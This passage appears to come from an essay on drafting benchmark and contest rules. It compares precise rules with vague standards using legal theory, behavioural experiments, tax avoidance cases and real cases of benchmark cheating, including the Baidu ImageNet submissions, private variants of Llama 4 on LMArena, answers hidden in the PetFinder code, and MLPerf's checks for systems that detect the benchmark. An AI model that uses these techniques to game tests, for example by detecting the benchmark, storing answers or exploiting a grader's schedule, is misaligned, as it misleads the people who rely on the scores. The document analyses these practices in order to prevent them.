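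In Calfee and Craswell's model, everyone has the same costs and benefits, so everyone errs in the same direction. Contest entrants differ in how openly they work and how likely a panel is to suspect them, so one clause can deter an honest entrant and still fail to stop a cheat. They also differ in how much risk they can bear. Calfee and Craswell show that when violators pay the full cost, dislike of risk strengthens the incentive to be overcautious. A doctoral student with one system and one deadline probably has more reason to avoid a vague boundary than a company with twenty systems.

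The harm from an uncertain standard also depends on how a panel chooses which entries to examine. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), more uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger deviations are more likely to bring enforcement. Most contest panels would work this way, since they look hardest at the entries that seem most suspicious.

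One remedy in Calfee and Craswell's model is to charge violators only for the harm they do beyond the permitted level. A slight violation then brings only a small penalty, so nobody has a reason to stay far below that level. A panel could do something similar by removing the offending component and scoring the rest of the system, instead of disqualifying the entry. On its own, this remedy deters too little, because some violators will still escape punishment. Dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment corrects that, but it would make the penalty too harsh if violators already had to pay for all the harm they did. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) likewise finds that this formula generally gives the wrong penalty under two of the three penalty systems it compares.

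### How people behave when the line is vague

These models assume that people calculate what they stand to gain or lose. In *Behavioral Equity*, Feldman and Smith (2013) observe that most research on vague law does the same and treats vagueness mainly as something that makes decisions more expensive. They focus more on how ambiguous standards and moral language can stop opportunists from exploiting loopholes in specific rules. If they are right, a vague clause might restrain people who would look for gaps in a precise one.

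Experiments give this idea only limited support. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared how willing people were to obey rules and standards, with and without information about social norms. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance unless people had that information, and norms of disobedience then had a much greater influence than norms of obedience. A second study found a similar relationship between the form of the law and self-interest. The form of a clause may therefore matter less than what entrants believe other entrants are doing.

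Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested 1,620 Americans online. Each had to move a circle to a red traffic light and then across a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they finished. The instructions said that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", but nobody would punish them for moving sooner. The light turned green after 12 seconds, and for half the groups it first turned yellow after 9 seconds.

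Among participants who did not see anyone else's choice, 58 percent waited for green when there was no yellow light, and 39 percent when there was. The share who moved on red did not change, so the drop came from people who moved on yellow, who gained at most three points, or 15 pence. Other participants first saw what an earlier participant had done. When that person moved after 9 seconds, while the light was still red, compliance also fell to 39 percent. When that person waited for green, it rose only to 64 percent. A yellow light and a bad example together had no more effect than either alone, which suggests that many people obey until they have a single excuse not to.

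A separate group of 1,606 people rated how socially appropriate each choice was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate). Moving after 9 seconds averaged 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow, so ambiguity reduced disapproval as well as obedience.

The rule was worded precisely in every group, and moving on yellow plainly broke it. Molleman and colleagues made the situation ambiguous, not the rule, so their result doesn't count against standards. It may be better evidence of how people treat a clear rule in circumstances that its author did not mention. An entrant is in much the same position when the conditions ban training on the test problems but do not mention translations of them. The experiment's stakes were also tiny and its participants anonymous, whereas entrants are usually named and have reputations to protect.

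Both studies found that bad examples had more influence than good ones, and a public leaderboard supplies bad examples. If a questionable entry stays near the top for weeks while the panel reviews it, other entrants may conclude that the organizer allows its method.

### Where contests differ from the models

Deterrence works best on entrants who expect to return. Many take part only once, so a ban from future rounds has little effect on them. Suppose a trick gains such an entrant 10, and the most the organizer can do is take back that gain and impose a further loss of 10. Deterring the trick then requires catching more than half of those who use it. A large company may fear public exposure more than any ban, so the severity of a sanction can depend on the entrant. Newcomers also don't know the panel's earlier decisions unless the organizer publishes them where newcomers can find them.

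A rule must also stay in use long enough to make up for the time spent writing it. With 20 entries a year and the earlier figures for errors, the invented rule saves 86 hours a year compared with the standard, so it makes up for its extra 180 hours of drafting in the third year. That wait is reasonable for a speed limit, but in machine learning the techniques that the rule describes may be out of date by then. If revising the rule takes more than 86 hours a year, it never makes up for the extra drafting time. A limit on submissions should stay useful longer than a list of forbidden techniques, because it doesn't depend on how the systems work.

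A shortage of time pushes organizers towards standards even when rules would take less work overall. A volunteer committee may not have 200 hours to spare before the contest opens, however much time a rule would save later. It may also count only its own time, which raises the break-even point in the invented contest from 33 entries to 72, because entrants do most of the work of following a standard. If the committee examines only the top three entries, it spends about 202 hours under the rule and 29 under the standard, however many people enter. With 2,000 entries, the entrants would spend 8,000 hours working out what the panel wants, compared with 2,000 hours under the rule.

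## Writing precise prohibitions

A cap on submissions is about the simplest precise rule an organizer can write, and a server can enforce it by counting. Rules against stored answers or systems that recognize the test need more careful wording, because someone has to find the violation inside the program or infer it from the program's behavior.

### Why organizers cap submissions

The algebra entrant who picked the best of twenty equally good variants raised the score by luck alone. The size of this gain depends on the number of variants. If the scores follow a bell curve and each variant's luck is independent, the highest of n scores lies on average roughly

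Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

standard deviations above what the variants deserve. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left. For 27 variants the fraction is 0.977, so the best score is about two standard deviations too high.

| Variants submitted | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
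| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 48 | 2.23 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The excess grows quickly at first and then slowly with the number of submissions, so a patient entrant can get most of the benefit while obeying a weekly limit. The ImageNet test had 100,000 images and the leading systems got about 5 percent of them wrong, so luck would move a score by a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If Baidu's systems were equally good, picking the best of the 48 that the limit allowed would gain about 0.15 points, and picking the best of 200 about 0.19. Both gains would be smaller if the systems made the same mistakes. Luck therefore added little to the score from the extra submissions. They may have helped more by showing the team which ideas to pursue, which this calculation leaves out.

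Repeated scores can also reveal the answers. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) deduced them in small batches for the first stage of a cancer-screening contest and reached a perfect score, which ranked fourth among 848 contestants. A cap on total submissions works better against both problems than a weekly cap.

Counting works only if the organizer runs the test. Computer makers usually run speed tests themselves, and nobody else sees how often. The industry consortium SPEC (2020) instead reduces the benefit of repetition by having a tester run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues explained in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) that MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, took the lowest result from five runs in its "server" category. A tester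 can still repeat the whole procedure in private and submit the best set. MLPerf (2019) called picking out the best runs "very naughty" but could only ask entrants not to do it.

### Baidu and the word "you"

ImageNet's organizers noticed the irregular submissions on 14 May 2015 and notified the Baidu team three days later. The server's records included more than 40 submissions in five days in March. On 22 May, the organizers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results. They also worried about new Baidu entries that built on those results, so they asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The press called this a ban, though the organizers had worded it as a request.

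Ren Wu, who led the team, had signed its apology but disputed the rule's meaning in an email to a trade publication after being dismissed by Baidu. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu argued that "you" in the weekly limit meant each person, since a limit on teams would have read "your team". The paper had five authors, so by Wu's reckoning the team was allowed about 260 submissions and made only about 200.

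The defence fails even if Wu was right that "you" meant each person. Five people could then have sent ten submissions a week, but Wu admitted that the team exceeded ten on two occasions. The burst in March was about four times that allowance. Wu's reading also doesn't explain why five people needed at least 30 accounts.

But Wu did have a point about the drafting. In a letter to Baidu staff, later reposted on a forum, the company's research chief Andrew Ng conceded "some ambiguity" in how the ImageNet rules applied but insisted that the team should have asked. He also said that junior engineers had heard rumours that other organizations used several accounts and took this to mean that they could too. As computer-systems engineers rather than vision researchers, he added, they did not understand why overfitting mattered. A sentence giving the reason for the cap might have helped them more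 than a tighter definition.

The contest platform DrivenData blocks the simplest way around a submission cap. The conditions of its beluga whale contest, *Where's Whale-do?*, include "One account per participant" and forbid private sharing of code or data outside a team. Without the ban on sharing, one research group could register as five teams. An organizer might combine these ideas by writing, "A team is everyone who privately shares code, data or scores for this contest. Each team may make 20 submissions in total, from one account." This settles Wu's question, but a team can still pick the best of 20, and a corrupt file still uses up a submission unless the organizer adds that files the server cannot read do not count.

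### Llama 4 on LMArena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. Users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time.

In early April 2025, Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena, and people who tried it wondered why. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from TechCrunch that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one users could get, "optimized for conversationality". LMArena has said that it has only ever published results for publicly available models, but that statement doesn't specify how much two versions can differ and still count as the same model.

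Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in one month before releasing Llama 4. Providers could see the private scores and decide what to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site and launched private variants of its own for the study.

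Singh and colleagues also found that providers received very unequal amounts of data from users' questions and votes. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena users ask, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

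LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the site. It also denies favouring any provider, saying that each could test as many variants as the system had room for and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

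LMArena estimated that choosing the best of many variants gains a provider about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The top score among 50 equally good variants is about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so the estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. By the same calculation, the best of 27 variants would gain about 10 points, or about 17 if each had received only 1,000 votes. A model with a 10-point lead wins just over 51 percent of the time, so luck of this size could decide a close race but could hardly move a mediocre model into second place.

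Singh and colleagues proposed limiting how many variants a provider could test at a time, to a number such as three, and requiring the site to publish every score permanently. The limit has the same weakness as ImageNet's weekly limit, because a provider could still test 27 variants in nine batches. Compulsory publication would do more good, because readers who saw all 27 scores could discount the best one, and the organizer could verify compliance from its own records.

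LMArena adopted neither. It planned instead that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. The policy in force a year later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows multiple private variants and sets no maximum. Scores from private testing remain preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, so the site's staff now use their judgment in place of the figures of ten and 2,000. The policy is firmer about substituted models. A provider that gives Arena users early access before the public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

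Fresh votes address luck, and the written confirmation addresses entries like Maverick's, but a provider can still tune its public model to please Arena voters. The Decoder quotes LMArena as calling optimization for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is fair if the site measures what its voters like. But anyone who reads the ranking as a measure of general ability should regard the same tuning as test-specific optimization, and no cap on variants would prevent it.

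### Banning stored answers

A limit on submissions would not have stopped the team that won a contest on the platform Kaggle for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site. Entrants predicted from a pet's listing how quickly it would be adopted. The winning team, BestPetting, took the $10,000 top prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1.

Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, discovered the cheating nine months after the contest closed, while helping PetFinder.my build the winning programs into its website. He found that BestPetting had obtained the answers for the test pets, probably by collecting them from a public website, and had hidden them in its code. DataRobot adds that the answers were disguised as a random-looking identifier for each row of data. Functions nested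 several layers deep, with dull names such as "get_dict", decoded them. Minixhofer calculated that without the answers, the program would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th.

Vice reports that the program used the true answer for only one pet in ten, to keep the score believable. That proportion looks wrong, since correcting a tenth of the predictions should not be enough to more than double a score. The disguise went undetected for nine months.

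Nobody needed to interpret a rule once Minixhofer had read the code. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it considered the key figure. Pleskov apologized, promised to return the prize money and lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. Inspection was the weak point, because Kaggle required winners to put their programs under an open-source licence but not to publish them. Minixhofer called this a loophole that even contest hosts misunderstood.

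A ban on stored answers should therefore include a way to check for them. MLPerf forbids systems to store "any queries, any query parameters, or any intermediate results" during its speed tests. Its load generator, the program that sends the test items, picks them at random and may pick the same one repeatedly. If it drew 24,576 times from a library of 1,024 images, each image would come up 24 times on average, and a system that stored its answers could skip most of the work. Reviewers therefore run the test once with every item different and once with repeats, as Reddi and colleagues describe. A system that runs much faster with repeats is probably storing answers. To detect answers stored before the run, reviewers switch to another data set and see whether speed or accuracy drops. The same check would have exposed BestPetting, whose program had no answers for new pets, without anyone reading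 its code.

MLPerf's ban on storing results deliberately rules out some legitimate optimization. Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that real services store results. They give the example of "I love you", which is one of Google Translate's most frequent requests and is not retranslated every time. They banned the practice because its benefit varies greatly between applications and because a large system could hold the benchmark's small data sets entirely in memory. A buyer who wants to know how fast a translation service will run may therefore get a misleadingly low figure.

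### Keeping benchmark names out of compiler settings

SPEC's CPU benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs programs drawn from real applications. The tester supplies the compiler, which turns each program's source code into machine instructions, and chooses its settings, called flags. A computer maker might create a flag that speeds up one benchmark program and nothing else. Under SPEC's rule 2.2.1, "Benchmark source file or variable or subroutine names must not be used" in flags or other build options. The rule also forbids flags that select alternative versions of a benchmark's code, with approved exceptions such as flags a program needs to run on a particular machine.

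Suppose a benchmark contains a subroutine called solve_grid, and the compiler accepts an instruction to treat that subroutine specially. The tester may not use that instruction. Testers must disclose their settings, and others must be able to rebuild the programs from the same configuration file, so a rival can prove a breach with a text search, without anyone having to decide whether the instruction is "general".

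Programmers sometimes single out their own subroutines in this way, so the rule excludes some ordinary practice. Taken literally, it would also ban a flag called "-fast" if a benchmark had a variable called "fast", even though the flag applied to every program. A reviewer would presumably ignore such a coincidence, but the rule makes no exception for it.

The more serious gap is that a compiler can recognize a benchmark without being given its name. It can detect a distinctive sequence of loops and apply a special optimization under an ordinary flag. To catch this, SPEC has to rely on a broader provision, rule 1.4, which requires methods to also help programs outside the benchmarks.

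SPEC has another precise rule that doesn't depend on identifying tricks. Every result must include a "base" score, for which the tester compiles all the programs in a group with the same set of optimizations. A flag that helps one program and slows down nine others therefore does little to raise the base score. An optional "peak" score allows different flags for each program, and readers can compare the two scores to see how much individual tuning added. Testers also may not alter the computer between programs. In one of SPEC's examples, a compiler patch speeds up one program and slows down another, and the tester may not install it for the first and remove it for the second.

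### Detecting the benchmark and encoding its data

MLPerf's rules for inference (running a finished AI model) directly ban benchmark detection: "The framework and system should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks." Reviewers test for one form of this by changing the random seed, the starting number that determines the order of the test items. MLPerf announces the official seed a week before the deadline, so an entrant could prepare for that exact sequence. If a system performs worse with other seeds, by more than the normal variation between runs, the entrant probably did.

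Changing the seed does not expose a system that recognizes the model it is running. But such recognition may be harmless. ResNet-50, one of the models in the test, was widely used to classify images, so software with special routines for it would have benefited many customers. Read literally, the ban would prohibit that software if it recognized the benchmark's model. MLPerf reduced the problem by listing permitted techniques, such as choosing a different numerical precision for each operation.

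It also listed forbidden techniques, including using knowledge of the load generator to predict busy and quiet periods. A similar clause in Terminal-Bench would have settled whether the CoreWars warrior could exploit the grader's fixed schedule. Reddi and colleagues describe the list of forbidden techniques as complete, but the April 2019 rules introduce it with "include, but are not limited to", which makes the items only examples. An entrant relying on the paper would therefore reach a different conclusion about an unlisted trick than one relying on the rules.

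Under another MLPerf rule, an implementation may not "encode any information about the content of the input dataset in any form". The rule is meant to stop entrants from building facts about the test images into their programs. Read literally, it would also ban calibration, a routine step in preparing a model for fast hardware.

A model typically stores its internal numbers in 32 bits each. Many chips work faster with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 values, so engineers must decide what range those values should cover. They run sample images through the model and record how large the numbers become at each stage. If the numbers run from 0 to 6, the 256 values can be about 0.024 apart. If other images produce numbers up to 12, the engineers must either double the spacing or cut off the largest values. They then build the chosen range into the program.

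That range is information about the content of images, so a clause banning the use of "any information in any form" prohibits it. But the same rules allow calibration with a data set that MLPerf supplies, which is a small part of the training data. The two clauses are compatible if "input dataset" means only the test images, but MLPerf does not define the term. Even then, some doubt remains, because calibration works only to the extent that the training images resemble the test images. MLPerf also lets entrants subtract an average from the image data if the model expects it, and that average also describes a data set.

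MLPerf entrants who calibrate run little risk of breaking the ban, because the permission to calibrate is more specific than the ban. An organizer who copies the ban without the permission runs a greater risk. Reddi and colleagues give a narrower version of the ban, under which entrants may not use statistics of the two data sets used to measure speed and accuracy. An organizer could write: "No part of an entry may depend on the test inputs. Entrants may calibrate on the supplied calibration set." The second sentence is a safe harbour, a stated practice that the organizer will never punish.

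Entrants can use a safe harbour to disguise a prohibited change. For example, an entrant might claim to be converting a model to 8 bits while replacing its weights with better ones. To prevent this, MLPerf required the description of a conversion method to be "much much smaller" than the weights it produces. Size is a sensible measure because a short formula cannot contain a whole new model, but MLPerf gave no ratio, so an entrant near the boundary would have to ask.

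### Disqualification for wrong answers and for tuning

Organizers reject entries for many reasons other than test-specific optimization. In MLPerf's first inference round, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the division with the strictest rules, and MLPerf released 166 of those results. Reddi and colleagues attribute the issues to causes such as insufficient accuracy, slow responses, too few queries and misread rules, and do not mention any entry tuned to the test. This may be partly because tuning is harder to find, since it can look like good engineering, while automatic checkers caught many of the other faults.

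Contests for automated reasoning programs face the same difference in proof. ICCMA, for example, tests programs that work out which arguments in a debate can be accepted together, given a list of which arguments attack which. ICCMA's *Rules* for 2025 are precise about correctness. In the main track, a program that classifies an argument as acceptable must also supply a set of compatible arguments that includes it, so anyone can check the answer. If a program gives a wrong answer, the organizers don't disqualify it immediately but try to give its developers time to repair it. If that fails, they can still list its correct results with a note that it made errors.

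ICCMA is stricter about resources. Outside its "No-Limits" track, it disqualifies programs that use more than one processor core and excludes those that merely combine several existing solvers. These rules keep the comparison fair but do not address tuning to the test items.

ICCMA's rules have no clause against stored answers. The contest relies on keeping its choice of problems secret until the results are final and on drawing them at random from groups of similar problems. But some of the problems come from earlier contests, so a program could benefit from a stored table of old answers. Checking the program's answers would not reveal the table, because a stored answer can be as correct as a computed one. Scrambling the problems would make such a table harder to use. As a further protection, ICCMA publishes every entrant's source code with the results, except in the No-Limits track. Kaggle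 lacked this protection in the PetFinder contest.

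## How precise rules are evaded in tax and accounting

Creative compliance means openly obeying a rule while defeating its purpose. Tax advisers and accountants do this more often than they break a rule and hide it, as the winners of the PetFinder contest did. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (McBarnet and Whelan, 1991) examines the practice, which governments and accounting bodies have fought for decades, with large sums at stake.

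### A lease on either side of a threshold

For about forty years, American accounting rules divided leases into two types. A company that leased a machine under a "capital" lease had to report the machine as an asset and the future rent as a debt, as if it had borrowed money to buy the machine. A company with an "operating" lease reported neither. A lease was capital if it met any one of four conditions, two of which were numerical. One was that the lease lasted at least 75 percent of the machine's useful life. The other was that the present value of the required payments (what they are worth today, given an interest rate) was at least 90 percent of the machine's value.

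Suppose a company leases a $1,000,000 machine for five years, or 71 percent of its seven-year life. The company pays rent at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 8 percent. The present value of the payments is the annual rent multiplied by about 3.993, which is (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08.

| | Rent of $226,000 a year | Rent of $225,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the rent | $902,000 | $898,000 |
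| Share of the machine's value | 90.2 percent | 89.8 percent |
| Type of lease | Capital | Operating |
| Debt the company must report | $902,000 | None |

If the company already has $1 million of debt and $1 million of its owners' money, the first lease raises its ratio of debt to equity from 1.0 to 1.9. The second leaves the ratio at 1.0, although the two contracts are nearly identical. The machine's owner could recover the $1,000 a year through an hourly charge, because rent that depended on how much the company used the machine didn't count towards the 90 percent. The threshold was exact but the interest rate was open to argument, so the company could instead keep the higher rent and argue for a rate of 8.5 percent, which would lower the rent's present value to 89.1 percent of the machine's value.

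Companies responded to these thresholds. *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards* (Imhoff and Thomas, 1988) found that companies moved from capital leases to operating leases after the rules took effect. In 2005 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future operating lease payments that they did not record as debts. Much of this was probably ordinary renting, so the figure is a poor measure of evasion.

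The American standard-setters eventually made the threshold matter less instead of moving it. Since 2019, public companies have had to report nearly all leases of either type as debts if they run longer than twelve months. A company now gains much less by keeping a lease just under the threshold, at 89.8 percent, though it may have a new reason to sign leases for exactly twelve months. Publishing every score an entrant receives similarly makes a cap on submissions matter less.

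### Weisbach's case for an anti-abuse standard

The drafters could instead have added rules that counted hourly charges and fixed the interest rate. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the law professor David Weisbach explains why a tax code made only of rules tends to grow in this way. In Kaplow's model, lawmakers can leave rare conduct out of their rules because it comes up too seldom to justify the drafting. Weisbach objects that a rare transaction soon becomes common if the law undertaxes it, because tax advisers find it and sell it.

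Suppose 10,000 company owners pay themselves salaries and five take their pay in gold. If the law taxes salaries at 40 percent and omits gold, an owner saves £120,000 by taking £300,000 in gold, and thousands will switch. Lawmakers then tax gold, and tax advisers move on to platinum. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to write rules in advance for transactions that people would carry out only to save tax.

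Weisbach proposes keeping the simple rule on salaries and adding a standard that lets officials and courts disallow arrangements that satisfy the words of the law but defeat its purpose. Under the standard, taxpayers gain less from exploiting gaps in the rule, so drafters can leave more of those gaps unfilled. The standard does not affect most taxpayers, because they take an ordinary salary.

This is a good argument for a catch-all clause, but it works only if the rule has a purpose that a judge can identify. It is easier to explain why the law taxes pay than why a lease becomes a purchase at 90 percent and not at 85. Anti-abuse standards also usually help only the tax authority, which can look past the form of a transaction. Taxpayers whom a crude rule overcharges generally can't escape it by appealing to its purpose. The standard therefore helps when a rule covers too little, but not when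 it covers too much. An evaluation organizer could let entrants appeal to a rule's purpose too, for example when a corrupt file has used up their weekly submission.

McBarnet and Whelan are more sceptical about replacing literal rules with broad principles. Companies press for guidance on what a principle means, and that guidance can become another set of rules to work around.

### The American economic substance doctrine

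In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another. If her company had given her those shares, she would have owed tax on their whole value as a dividend. Instead, she created a third company, had her company transfer the shares to it, and closed it six days after founding it. The shares passed to her, and she sold them for $133,333. She deducted $57,325 as their cost and reported a capital gain of $76,008. The tax statute exempted transfers made in a corporate "reorganization", and each of her steps fitted the statute's definition.

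The US Supreme Court ruled against the taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) because the transaction had no business purpose and so was not what Congress had meant by a reorganization. Courts built the economic substance doctrine partly on this decision, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails this test, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the tax return didn't disclose the relevant facts, even if the taxpayer acted reasonably and in good faith.

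Until 2022, tax examiners needed a senior executive's approval to invoke the 2010 provision, which probably kept its use down. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the New York University Law Review, examines more than a century of court opinions on corporate tax schemes. It concludes that the opinions together show where legal planning becomes abuse, contrary to the common complaint that the outcomes are muddled. Choi, however, argues in *The substantive canons of tax law* that judges' differing approaches produce inconsistency and confusion. Judges have traditionally weighed a list of facts about the taxpayer's case without considering the statute at issue, but some consider it anyway.

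Both may be right, since courts can reach fairly predictable results by inconsistent reasoning. But no earlier result covers a new transaction, so an adviser planning one has to rely on the reasoning.

### The UK rule and its panel

The UK general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), which is a standard despite its name, has applied to arrangements made since July 2013. It grew out of a study led by the barrister Graham Aaronson. According to guidance on the rule from the UK tax authority (HMRC, 2020), the study recommended a narrow provision aimed at abusive schemes. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still allow it if another person could reasonably disagree.

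Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) explains that HMRC must normally refer an arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an advisory panel before it can cancel a tax advantage under the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR). Three panel members consider whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, and they may say they lack the information to decide. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it, and HMRC has to prove the abuse. The panel members are independent tax specialists, not HMRC staff, according to HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule*.

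The GAAR advisory panel's first opinion appeared in August 2017, four years after the GAAR took effect. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) counted four by that December, and Tax Adviser counted 19 by June 2022. These figures are minimums, because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity. According to Stein's *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (2022), the first published opinion in a taxpayer's favour came after 20 in HMRC's favour.

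But by 2021, HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to taxpayers, or nearly 200 for every opinion that Tax Adviser counted. Advisers had sold the same schemes to many clients, so one opinion could settle many cases, as a precedent does.

HMRC's run of successes is a poor guide to difficult cases. Tax Adviser found that at least 80 percent of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors, and complained that taxpayers learned little from the repetition about where else the GAAR might apply. The subjects have since varied somewhat. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026), the panel rejected a scheme for avoiding inheritance tax by giving shares to an employee trust. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) again concerned disguised pay, but in a case about penalties for businesses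 that enable such schemes.

BKL's *Participator loans* (2022) describes a company that had lent money to its main shareholder and would owe tax unless the shareholder repaid it within nine months of the end of the accounting year. The shareholder repaid it just in time by borrowing from another company in the same group. The shareholder's advisers admitted that the purpose was to avoid the tax, but the 2022 opinion still went in the taxpayer's favor.

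The panel accepted the arrangement anyway, because the second loan could itself lead to a tax charge if the shareholder failed to repay it, and because borrowing to repay a debt was neither contrived nor abnormal. The panel also called the law's failure to cover loans within a group "a big and obvious matter" and thought that the GAAR could not fill such a gap. BKL, an accountancy firm, expected HMRC to seek new legislation instead. A contest panel could adopt the same limit. If the conditions leave an obvious gap and an entrant uses it by ordinary means, the organizer should fix the conditions rather than punish the entrant under a catch-all clause.

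Courts have had little chance to review the panel's work. Wired Orthodontics Ltd bought £300,000 of gold for its two directors, who sold it immediately. According to Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024), they used the proceeds to pay the company's bill for the gold. In return, the company credited them with loans that they could draw on once it had profits. HMRC argued that the scheme failed under ordinary tax law or, failing that, under the GAAR. Tax Journal reports that this 2023 case was the first in which HMRC relied on the GAAR before a tribunal. The tribunal accepted the first argument, so it did not rule on the GAAR. In 2024 a higher tribunal found that the taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal.

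Tax Journal suggests that the penalty discourages challenges. A taxpayer who contests the panel's view and loses must pay an extra 60 percent of the tax. If the tax is £100,000, a taxpayer who gives in pays £100,000, while one who fights pays nothing after winning and £160,000 after losing. Ignoring legal fees, fighting is cheaper on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 37.5 percent. The penalty therefore keeps weak cases out of court, along with some that would have helped clarify the GAAR's limits.

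### What accountants do under precise and vague standards

Neither country's record shows how the same people would have behaved under a differently worded law. Accounting researchers have studied this more directly.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one large accounting firm, who described 515 occasions when they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported profit. Under precise standards, managers tended to do this by structuring transactions, as in the lease example, where an auditor has no rule to cite against a lease at 89.8 percent. Under imprecise standards, they tended to rely on favourable judgments instead. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers used the method that suited the standard than when they used the other one.

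The study establishes fairly well that managers change their method of manipulation to suit the wording of a standard. It is sometimes taken as evidence that precise standards cause more manipulation, but it doesn't show that, because it relies on auditors' memories and includes only the attempts they noticed.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports experiments, which are better suited to showing cause. Experienced preparers of company accounts decided how to report a lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to report the lease in a way that flattered the company beyond what the facts supported. One plausible reason is that a numerical threshold protects people who stay just below it, whereas people relying on a vague standard know that someone may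 later disagree with them.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting*, found that practising tax professionals gave about as aggressive advice under a strict, explicit standard as under a vague one. Their clients stood to gain from an aggressive tax return, and the professionals had to judge whether the evidence for the client's position was strong enough to meet the standard. They interpreted the vague standard leniently, and when the researchers replaced it with the stricter one, they judged the evidence to be stronger instead.

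So neither vague nor precise wording restrained these professionals. The results may differ from those of Agoglia and colleagues because the two groups judged different things. The length of a lease and the rent are mostly plain numbers, so a precise standard leaves little to interpret. The strength of a legal argument is a matter of opinion, and someone who wants a particular answer can adjust that opinion to fit any threshold. The groups also had different loyalties, since a tax adviser works for a client who wants to pay less tax.

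If an organizer bans training texts "more than 90 percent similar" to a test item without naming the program that measures similarity, an entrant can try several programs and report the most favourable result, much as the company in the lease example could argue for a higher interest rate. The organizer should expect entrants to use this freedom as the tax professionals did.

### How far this applies to AI contests

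Like tax advisers, the strongest entrants in AI contests are experts with a lot to gain, and they can see exactly where a numerical limit lies. Some entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf bent its precise rules much as tax advisers do. Weisbach's point about rare conduct probably applies even more strongly to contest entrants, because a tax adviser has to notice a gap and find clients for it, whereas an automatic tuning program can find one by trial and error. If entrants publish their code, others can copy the trick the same day. An organizer therefore can't assume that a loophole is harmless just because nobody has used it yet.

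HMRC must refer a case to outsiders and then prove it, and the taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal. In many contests, the same few people write the conditions, accuse the entrant and decide the case. HMRC's safeguards help to make a vague law tolerable, and an organizer who borrows the wording of the GAAR without them is much less constrained than HMRC. Organizers could also easily borrow the double reasonableness test, so that a panel would disqualify an entry only if nobody could reasonably regard its technique as a fair way to compete. That would let some doubtful entries through, but it would protect honest entrants who have nowhere to appeal. The UK's timetable, however, would be too slow for a contest that ends in two months.

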